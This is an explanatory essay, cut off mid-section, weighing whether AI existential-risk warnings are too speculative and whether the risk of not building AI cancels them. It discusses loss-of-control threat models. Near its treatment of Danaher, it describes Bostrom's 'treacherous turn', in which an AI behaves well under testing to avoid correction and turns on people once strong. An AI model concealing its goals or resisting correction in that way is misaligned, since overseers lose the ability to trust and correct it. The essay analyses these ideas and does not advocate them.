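# Is existential risk from AI too speculative to act on, and does the risk of not building AI cancel it out?

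## What is the argument, and what does it conclude?

Some researchers, company heads and politicians warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans, and some of them want governments to slow its development or ban part of it. Critics often reply that these catastrophes are hypothetical, and that anyone can just as easily imagine a catastrophe that comes from not building AI. They conclude that the warnings give no reason to hold back. Critics mostly make this case in opinion pieces and interviews. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that hardly any scholarly publications develop the sceptical position rigorously, although the press covers it at length.

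Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI, gave a short version of the argument in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in the online magazine Persuasion in July 2026. He was replying to Andrea Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), an essay in the same magazine. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban. Kaplan thinks the claim that AI will destroy humanity is easy to rebut. He replaces "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and says the result sounds much more plausible. He then lists real threats to human survival, such as an asteroid strike, runaway climate change, or mass starvation after supply chains or power grids collapse, and asks whether advanced AI might help with them. If it might, he argues, hampering AI could deprive humanity of the tools it needs to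 protect itself.

In the rest of his essay, he attacks three assumptions he thinks the warnings depend on: that one can measure machine intelligence against human intelligence, that AI systems will improve themselves without limit, and that they will develop goals of their own. He replies that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than like a quantity. He says self-improvement has limits, just as a web browser can never fetch a page before the user asks for it, and that computers have only the goals people give them. He opposes a ban, but he wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

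### The terms of the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to count only extinction, since that is what most people in the debate have in mind. The wider definition also includes a world where humans survive under a permanent tyranny.

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field, though people on the same side of the debate sometimes define it differently. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025 whose text Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Miotti adds that they would be fully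 autonomous and able to overpower national security institutions. Kaplan expects a superintelligent AI to wait for instructions. Such a system could fit the open letter's description but not Miotti's, which requires full autonomy.

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about, specific enough for someone to check. The two that matter most here are loss of control and misuse. In loss of control, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes under this term both cases where AI systems actively undermine control and cases where people passively cede it. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to design a pathogen.

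These should be kept apart because Kaplan's replies don't address them equally. His case against machine goals and runaway self-improvement concerns loss of control. On misuse, he concedes that AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but answers that the same AI could help design the vaccine. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argued in *ASI existential risk* that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and then mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether, even though the power such a technology would give people is dangerous by itself.

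### The argument in premises

Arguments about AI risk often leave out steps. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects that guests drew on the Lex Fridman podcast. About three-quarters of those conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The reconstruction below therefore includes the premises critics usually skip. A critic need not endorse every step.

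The speculation objection goes like this:

1. Scenarios of AI catastrophe rest on assumptions about future systems that have little or no evidence behind them.
2. Scenarios with so little evidence behind them should not guide decisions about restricting a technology.
3. Therefore, scenarios of AI catastrophe should not guide decisions about restricting AI.

The symmetry objection takes a different route:

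4. For any scenario in which building advanced AI leads to catastrophe, someone can construct a scenario in which not building it leads to a catastrophe of the same size.
5. The evidence for the scenarios about not building is just as good as the evidence for the scenarios about building.
6. Restrictions strict enough to prevent the AI catastrophes would also deprive humanity of the AI that could prevent the other ones.
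7. When equally bad and equally well-supported scenarios lie on both sides of a choice, neither set should decide it.
8. Therefore, scenarios of AI catastrophe should not decide whether to build advanced AI.

Premise 6 is easy to overlook. Campaigners for a ban generally don't propose to give up all AI. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, written for the British broadcaster LBC, says that AI in general is vital for defence, science and the economy, and that the ban would cover only superintelligence. If a ban can be limited in that way, medical research, for example, could continue with the permitted kinds of AI, and much of the benefit supposedly lost to the ban would be kept. Kaplan replies that no test separates current systems from superintelligent ones, so an effective ban would have to stop all related research and pull the leading models from the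 market. Without that reply, he would have shown that AI is useful, but not that banning superintelligence would mean losing those benefits.

When Koçak and colleagues compared optimists and pessimists on existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. This suggests that people mainly dispute premises 1, 5 and 6, which are claims about how AI will develop and what it will do. However, the sample comes from one podcast with a strong bent towards science and technology, and its speakers left over 40% of their value judgements unstated. People tend to assume premises like 2 and 7, which lay down how to decide under poor evidence, without stating them, so the low number of open disagreements doesn't show that those premises are sound.

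A person can hold either objection without the other. For example, the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic and OpenAI are able to create superintelligent AI at all. This is the strongest form of the speculation objection, but it doesn't support the symmetry objection. If superintelligence can't be built, humanity loses nothing by not having it, and banning it would not cause a catastrophe.

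In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) grants that superintelligence would bring unprecedented risks, including catastrophic misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. He also argues that not building it is deadly, since "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" of age and illness. He therefore rejects the speculation objection but accepts something like premise 4. His claim differs from that premise because humanity has not suffered an existential catastrophe if everyone now alive dies in the ordinary way and their descendants carry on. He also rejects premise 7, and weighs the two sets of dangers instead of treating them as cancelling.

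Critics who raise both objections are best read as offering the second as a fallback. They argue first that the evidence for existential risk from AI is too thin to count, and then that if thin evidence does count, so does thin evidence for the risk of not building AI. This is a legitimate way to argue, as long as they don't rely on both objections at once.

### Three different conclusions

Suppose the premises hold. People still draw at least three conclusions from them, often without noticing that they have moved from one to another.

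The most modest conclusion, the "disregard conclusion", is that we should ignore imagined catastrophes both from building AI and from not building it, and decide about AI on more ordinary grounds, such as jobs, medicine or privacy. To support it, a critic has to show either that the scenarios on both sides have too little evidence to count, or that they match closely enough in size and support to offset each other. A rough resemblance isn't enough. If one side has a detailed threat model with steps that researchers can test, and the other has only a sentence beginning "AI might have saved us from", they don't offset each other. The disregard conclusion also doesn't favour building AI, because it only removes one consideration from the decision.

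A bolder conclusion is that the balance favours building AI, because AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. This is mostly what Kaplan argues, since his swap is supposed to make the hopeful version sound more plausible, not just equally plausible. The balance conclusion needs much more evidence than the disregard conclusion. A critic needs some idea of how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, how large the background risk is (the chance of death or catastrophe from other causes), and how much of that background risk only AI would remove.

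Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces a 4% chance of existential catastrophe this century without advanced AI, and that advanced AI would halve that to 2%. If *p* is the chance that AI itself causes a catastrophe, the chance of survival is 96% without AI and (1 − *p*) × 98% with it. Building AI therefore improves the odds of survival only if *p* is below about 2%. If the background risk is smaller, or AI removes less of it, *p* must be lower still. This calculation leaves out every benefit except survival, so it can't settle the question by itself. But it shows why pointing out that AI might save humanity isn't enough, since AI could be very useful against asteroids and pandemics and still raise the total risk.

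The last conclusion, which we can call the self-refutation conclusion, is about rules more than about AI. Some people who favour restrictions appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against serious threats before there is scientific certainty. The crudest version forbids anything that might lead to catastrophe. Both building AI and not building it might do so, so the rule forbids both and nobody can obey it. Critics who draw this conclusion have to show that a bare possibility is enough to trigger the rule, that it covers omissions as well as actions, and that no more careful version avoids the problem, such as one that requires a minimum of evidence. They also have to show that their opponents rely on the rule. Miotti mostly doesn't. He argues that AI capabilities are advancing faster than research into how to control them and that no technical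 solution is in sight. Those claims may be wrong, but a paradox about precaution isn't evidence against them.

The disregard and balance conclusions are also incompatible. Anyone who says that AI will probably save humanity from extinction is basing the decision on an imagined catastrophe, which the disregard conclusion rules out.

### "Inaction", and the difference between never and later

Much of the confusion arises because people use "inaction" for opposite things. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between dangerous surgery and no treatment. In this comparison, doing nothing means not building superintelligence. But in November 2026, the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers had to warn about the "catastrophic consequences of inaction" before Congress regulated the industry (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI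 Race Grow*). She was referring to leaving the companies alone to go on building.

Both usages make sense, because the two speakers have different actors in mind. Humanity as a whole has to act to get superintelligence, while a legislature has to act to stop it, since firms are already working on it. Shifting from one actor to the other within an argument causes problems. For example, the effect of "We shouldn't act on speculation" depends on who is being addressed, although it sounds like neutral caution. Development continues if a legislature follows this advice, but would stop if the advice were followed by a company that hopes to cure ageing with a machine nobody has yet built. The choice of whom to address therefore determines which side gets the benefit of the doubt, and neither objection establishes who that should be.

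"Not building" AI can mean forgoing it permanently or delaying it. Forgoing superintelligence gives up all its benefits. Delaying it gives up the benefits that would have come during the wait, including the lives of people who die in the meantime, and leaves humanity exposed to the background risk for longer, but it also allows time for safety research. Bostrom models the two separately, the first as a one-off choice between launching now and never launching, and the second as a choice of when to launch.

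Most actual proposals favour some form of delay. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for companies to slow the pace of improvement so that risk prevention could keep up, in a post quoted in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. The Statement on Superintelligence, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. That delay would be of unknown length, and the conditions might never be met. Miotti names no condition for lifting his ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, and they want a treaty of unlimited duration.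 Yet even they seem, on Bostrom's reading, to favour building it eventually, after a very long wait.

So a critic who accuses all these people of condemning humanity to live without AI's cures for ever is treating a delay as a permanent loss. A serious reply is that a delay can become permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI progress depends on a momentum of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause probably means an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. This might be right about investors. But the same account leaves Moore's law, the long-run fall in the cost of computing, still at work, so it describes a slower route to superintelligence. To show that the loss would be permanent, one would also need a reason why nobody would try again once computing had become much cheaper.

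Kaplan's argument is also in tension with itself. He dismisses the warnings as "unsupported speculation", then writes in the next sentence, "What marvels await I can barely imagine." He does have evidence for some benefits. Colleagues across Stanford tell him that AI is speeding up their research, and he cites self-driving cars as a proven way to cut the toll of road accidents by 80 to 90%. But present-day AI already does these things, or nearly does, and they are not evidence that a future system will deflect an asteroid or produce a universal vaccine. The swap to "save humanity" relies on benefits of that scale. A critic who rejects every forecast without a track record has to reject forecasts of those benefits too, which leaves the hopeful side of the swap nearly empty, while a critic who accepts them has to judge the warnings by the same looser standard of evidence.

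## Are forecasts of AI catastrophe only speculation?

The speculation objection starts from the premise that scenarios of AI catastrophe have little or no evidence behind them. Whether that is true depends on what "speculative" means. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, calls speculation a way of conceptualising beyond the factual, which combines imagination with extrapolation from existing knowledge. By that definition every forecast about a machine nobody has built is speculative, so the word settles very little. Critics use it for at least five separate complaints:

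- Nothing like the event has ever happened, so nobody can count past cases.
- No tested theory predicts it.
- It depends on a long chain of assumptions, and any of them could fail.
- Nobody can test it, because no observation would show the warning to be wrong.
- The probability attached to it is only somebody's personal judgement.

Some gaps in the evidence for a forecast are less damaging than others, because something else can make up for them. Before July 1945 nobody had set off a nuclear explosion, but physicists had good reason to expect one, because they had a theory they trusted. Similarly, an estimate that rests only on judgement might still be useful if the person giving it has often been right. To show that forecasts of AI catastrophe are useless, a critic has to rule out this kind of support.

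### Three ways to justify a number

The most careful argument that these forecasts are too speculative to act on comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI because of a 10% risk must therefore explain to the public where the 10% comes from, and it has to get that explanation from the forecaster. They think forecasters have only three ways to give one.

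One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class, and choosing a different class might shift the estimate by 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps anyone judge whether people will develop superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

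Some optimists have the same problem, because they also generalize from a reference class. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), optimists point out that most doomsday scenarios, from the population explosion to the Y2K computer bug, didn't come true, because people adjusted and fixed the problems. This reference class is biased, since nobody would be around to record a prediction of human extinction that came true.

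Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a model, as astronomers do for asteroids. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how much dust would cause agriculture to collapse worldwide. With AI, the unknowns concern technological progress and governance. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI would need roughly as many computations as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much less reliable than asteroid physics. The assumption also doesn't address loss of control.

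That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with training and strong records in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade each other about existential risks. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave 1% or more. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly familiar stories about superintelligent AI and hardly any quantitative models.

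Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters' records on other questions can't tell us whom to believe, and they support this with a calculation. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. If the true probability is one in a million, G's forecast is 10,000 times too high. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only about one question in a hundred, and G loses few points even there. If ε is G's floor of 1%, the average gap between their scores is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, two standard ways of scoring forecasts. Chance makes each average score vary by about √(0.1/*N*) after *N* questions. To distinguish the gap from this noise, *N* has to be around 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million questions) with the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) with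 the Brier score.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So a tournament devoted to rare events could identify people who overstate their probability. A harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor raise separately, is that skill at predicting elections, or even other rare events, may not carry over to AI.

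Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That burden of proof may be a good rule for governments, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

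If billions of lives are at risk, even a 1% chance of catastrophe implies such a large expected loss that it seems to justify stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and add that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected in the comments that the uncertainty applies to both sides. This seems logically right to me, because the claim that a policy raises existential risk from AI is itself a forecast about that risk and needs the same kind of support.

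Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the argument. In September 2026, *At a glance*, an index of their writing, still listed the essay among their foundational ones. In their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, they again declined to quantify probabilities and made predictions that others could check. Their tone has softened a little. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said existential threats were among the valid things to worry about and that he was glad people were researching them. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan allowed that precaution is sometimes warranted, though it needs a stronger justification than a response to proven harm.

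### What a rough number is good for

In reply to the 2024 essay, Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argued that probabilities are useful even for events without a clear reference class. People make claims about the future anyway, and words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. Numbers also let others track who keeps getting things wrong. In her example, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while news outlets were still publishing contradictory predictions. Russia invaded on 24 February.

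In another of her examples, two people put existential risk from AI at one in a million and at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. Comparing their forecasts shows which events they disagree about, and so what to watch for.

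The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, multiplied by a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe after it, already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. But this mistake rather supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have spotted it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

The Ukraine example supports a narrower claim than the one in dispute. Whether Russia would invade was settled within weeks, and forecasters could watch troops gather. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that sort, including those about AI's abilities or economic effects. Hickman's best point is that identifying the precursors of a catastrophe is more useful to policymakers than knowing the exact probability of extinction. A government can prepare for those precursors without deciding whether that probability is 1% or 10%.

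### What the surveys found

The largest survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents estimated the chance of an outcome that Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes as human "extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of them put it at 5% or more. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the question had four versions, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

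The version with the 10% median asked only about catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI. That is narrower than extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, so it can't be more likely. Different respondents answered the two versions, so the difference doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves, but it suggests that wording can double the median.

AI Impacts also answers the complaint that unworried people dropped out partway through the survey, since 95% of those who answered at least one question finished it. That figure excludes researchers who ignored the invitation, which is the source of bias Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

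Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the existential-risk and AI safety communities answered a survey, and their median probability for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with a mean of 34%. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey, but the 3% isn't comparable with those probabilities. The survey asked researchers open-ended questions instead of giving them scenarios to rate, so someone who didn't bring up extinction might still give it a 5% chance if asked.

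The most recent panel mostly forecasts things that people will be able to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters gave much lower extinction estimates than AI experts in 2022 but expected this ability sooner, so low estimates of extinction don't have to come from doubts about AI progress. Even checkable questions can be framed badly, and the institute had to revise an earlier report from the panel after critics found an error in how it had framed one.

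### The Coxon episode

This argument about numbers reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had over 150 million views within two days (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

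Hubinger later added that current models pose a low risk and that he worries about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI, according to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

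Journalists often lined up such estimates as if they all measured the same thing. They don't:

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% | CBS News |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | AI causes human extinction | Not given | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | 25% | Axios |
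| AI experts, 2022 (median) | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas most people hear it as they would a 10% chance of a plane crashing. Hubinger's posts didn't explain how he derived his figure, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint fully applies to it. His statement that Anthropic has no plan is different because he works on that problem, other people can ask the company to produce a plan, and the statement matters even to someone who ignores the 10%.

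In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that hardly anyone questioned where the claims of AI catastrophe came from, because people assumed that those who make the technology must know best. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of geniuses whose creations no one else can understand. His main objection is to this framing rather than to the estimated probabilities of catastrophe.

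Ball is right that training language models doesn't make somebody an expert on how societies respond to danger. Insiders have also been wrong. Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. But a doubtful source doesn't make a claim false, and the suspicion that these warnings are marketing fits some insiders badly. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Insiders also see unreleased systems before anyone else does, so their reports of how fast AI is improving can be useful even if they are poor judges of the risk of extinction.

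### What the scholarly literature adds

Even if the estimates come without reasons, academic papers may supply them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Fribourg, looked for such reasons in peer-reviewed work. In September 2024 they searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 entries, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after a closer reading, with at least two of the three reviewers reading each one.

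Many of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed defined dangerous AI by comparing it to a human rival, and a considerable proportion relied on machines becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous without showing how this would happen. Many also calculated probabilities and dates, which the reviewers think made guesses look objective. Almost no paper discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that self-improving AI would run into resource limits and diminishing research productivity. The reviewers conclude that the scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

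The review gives good grounds for distrusting much of this literature, but weaker grounds for dismissing the risk. The reviewers acknowledge that much of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals, and their search ended two years before the Coxon episode, so it missed most of the recent evidence from tests and incidents. They mostly write "many" or "almost no" rather than giving counts. An argument for the risk is poor if it assumes that a machine must become conscious before it can be dangerous, but the risk doesn't depend on that assumption, since a system could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything.

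### Long chains of assumptions

Critics often point out that a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong, so it can be unlikely even if each of them is plausible. Suppose extinction by misaligned AI requires four things: people build superintelligence this century, it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, nobody corrects it in time, and humanity dies out as a result. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

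That multiplication is valid only if each figure is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones hold. Suppose the first premise has a 50% chance, but each of the three later ones has an 80% chance once the earlier ones are true, perhaps because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be good at avoiding correction. The total is then 25.6%. Dependence can also lower the total. If early signs of misalignment made people so careful that the chance of failing to correct it fell to 20%, and the other premises stayed at 50%, the total would be 2.5%. If we know only that each premise is 50% likely on its own, the total could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

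The example also describes only one route to disaster. If there were four independent routes, each with a 6.25% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%. Real routes share premises, since most require someone to build very capable AI first. If all four share that premise at 50%, and each needs three more of its own at 50%, the chance of at least one happening is about 21%.

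Small disagreements about the premises also multiply. Somebody who gives each of the four premises 40% gets a risk of 2.6%, while somebody who gives each 70% gets 24%. This partly explains why intelligent people who have read the same arguments can disagree by a factor of ten. Nor is a long chain of premises a reason to round the risk down to zero. In the earlier illustration, where advanced AI would halve a 4% background risk, building it improved the odds of survival only if its own risk was below about 2%, and a risk of 6.25% is about three times that.

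### Could anything count against the warning?

The philosopher John Danaher raised a different worry in *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). Sceptical theists reject the argument that seemingly pointless suffering is evidence against God. They say that humans can't expect to understand God's reasons, so our failure to find a reason for some suffering doesn't show that there isn't one. Their critics reply that if appearances are such a poor guide, it becomes hard to trust our other moral judgements as well.

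Danaher found a similar argument in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, so that people don't correct it, and acts against them once it is strong enough. If that is possible, good behaviour in tests doesn't show that a system is safe, and it's hard to see what would. Danaher thought one could treat this either as an absurd consequence, and so a reason to reject the warning, or as an extra reason to share Bostrom's concern.

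The worry is serious, but by the rules of probability, anyone who would become more worried if a system misbehaved in a test has to become at least slightly less worried if it behaves well. Suppose you think there's a 50% chance that a system is misaligned, that a misaligned system would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and that an aligned one would always pass. After a pass, your estimate should fall only to about 47%, because the test is weak. A test that a misaligned system would pass only 10% of the time would bring the estimate down to about 9%. So evidence can weaken the warning, although the warning does imply that tests of behaviour are poor evidence about systems clever enough to recognise them. Danaher's comparison does fit someone who says that even a pass on the better test should change nothing.

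A long halt in AI progress would also weaken the warning, as would a reliable way of reading a system's goals from its inner workings. But nobody can observe the final step and then revise the theory.

### Not knowing the risk does not make it low

Even if the critics are right that nobody can estimate the risk, it doesn't follow that the risk is small. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander criticized the economist Tyler Cowen for reasoning, as he saw it, that AI will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers spot an enormous alien starship heading for Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't take that as a reason to relax.

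The mistake is easy to make, because "there's no evidence for a 10% risk" sounds a lot like "there's evidence for a risk of about zero". Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid it, since their argument is about what a government can justify to its citizens. But a policymaker who reads their essay and then plans as if the risk were negligible is still assuming a low probability. Alexander's point doesn't show that the risk is high, either. Most things that people can imagine but can't rule out never happen, and a critic can fairly ask why AI should be more like the starship than like those. The answer has to come from particular threat models and the evidence for each of their steps.

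### Does the charge apply to the benefits?

Grba criticises utopian forecasts of AI as well as alarming ones, and the five complaints do apply to both. Nobody has seen a machine cure ageing, and no tested theory predicts that one will. The hope also depends on four steps: people build superintelligence, it does what they want, it solves the biology, and the treatment reaches patients. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of all four is again 6.25%.

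Forecasts of more ordinary economic gains also rely heavily on judgement. To study AI's economic effects, the Forecasting Research Institute and its co-authors (2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 ordinary people. Even the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, in *FP! Week In Review #41*, calls it absurd for a scenario to have the economy grow by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037. Narayanan told Mounk that bottlenecks will slow AI's effects, "both good and bad".

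Present-day benefits of AI, such as the faster research that Kaplan cites, have better support than predicted benefits, and present-day harms likewise have better support than predicted harms. A fair comparison therefore weighs benefits against harms that have similar support, which means comparing speculative cures with speculative catastrophes.

One real difference between the two sides is that people can test a promised cure on a few patients and learn from the failures, so years without success count against the promise. Nobody can test human extinction on a small scale, and we would see no past case of it whether the risk was large or small. The lack of a past case therefore tells us much less about the catastrophe than a lack of successful trials would tell us about the cure.

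## When does the possibility of an opposite outcome defeat a warning?

In the early 2000s people argued about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, much as they now argue about AI. Critics warned of implants that control people's minds and self-replicating machines that replace the human race. Enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy, an end to major diseases and the revival of people frozen by cryonics companies. Nobody knew whether any of this would be technically feasible. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson noticed that each camp saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played it down in its own.

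Ordinary risk analysis couldn't settle the dispute, because it estimates the probabilities of well-defined accidents with familiar technologies, such as a bomb going off by mistake. Hansson describes nanotechnology as a case of "great uncertainty", in which people don't know the probabilities and may not know what their options are, what those options could lead to, or which experts to trust. He therefore examined the structure of the arguments, which doesn't require knowing how the technology will turn out.

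### Arguments from what could happen

A mere possibility argument is Hansson's term for an argument that draws a conclusion about an action only from what it could lead to. If *A* is the action and *B* is a bad result, the negative form is:

1. *A* can lead to *B*.
2. *B* should not happen.
3. Therefore, we should not do *A*.

In the positive form, *B* is a good result and the conclusion is that we should do *A*. For example, one could argue that we shouldn't develop nanotechnology because it could lead to new means of mind control, or that we should because it could lead to devices that clear blocked arteries.

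Anyone can make up such arguments without limit. Causes interact in such complex ways that almost any action, or failure to act, could, for instance, start a social conflict that ends in a war. A possibility that applies equally to every option gives no reason to prefer one of them, and Hansson would leave it out of most decisions unless someone can explain why it is more credible for one option than for another. To check whether a warning has this problem, he suggests applying it to other technologies. If it fits them just as well, it gives little reason to single out the one in dispute.

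Sometimes a mere possibility is enough to justify a warning. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to believe it is, yet he would be foolish to ignore the warning. Hansson compares this with a demand to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, because they could turn out to be toxic after years of use. That is possible too, but the devices could also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, whereas the visitor would give up only a joke by heeding the warning.

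The pistol is a counterexample to the simplest version of the speculation objection, that a possibility without evidence should never influence a decision. It is a weaker argument for banning superintelligence. Everyone understands how a loaded pistol kills, so the only unknown is whether this one is loaded, and the visitor loses nothing by heeding the warning. But people disagree about how a superintelligence would kill anyone, and we might lose a great deal by doing without one.

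Hansson thinks people misuse these arguments by considering only the possibilities someone happens to have mentioned, and by picking the ones that suit the view they already hold. He proposes two tests that both require people to look for possibilities that point the other way.

### The test of alternative effects

This test asks whether the action could just as plausibly have an opposite result that matters at least as much. Against a warning, it goes like this:

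1. *A* can lead to the bad result *B*, so we should not do *A*.
2. However, *A* can also lead to a good result, *B′*, which is no less plausible than *B*.
3. It is at least as urgent to bring about *B′* as to avoid *B*.
4. Therefore, we should do *A*.

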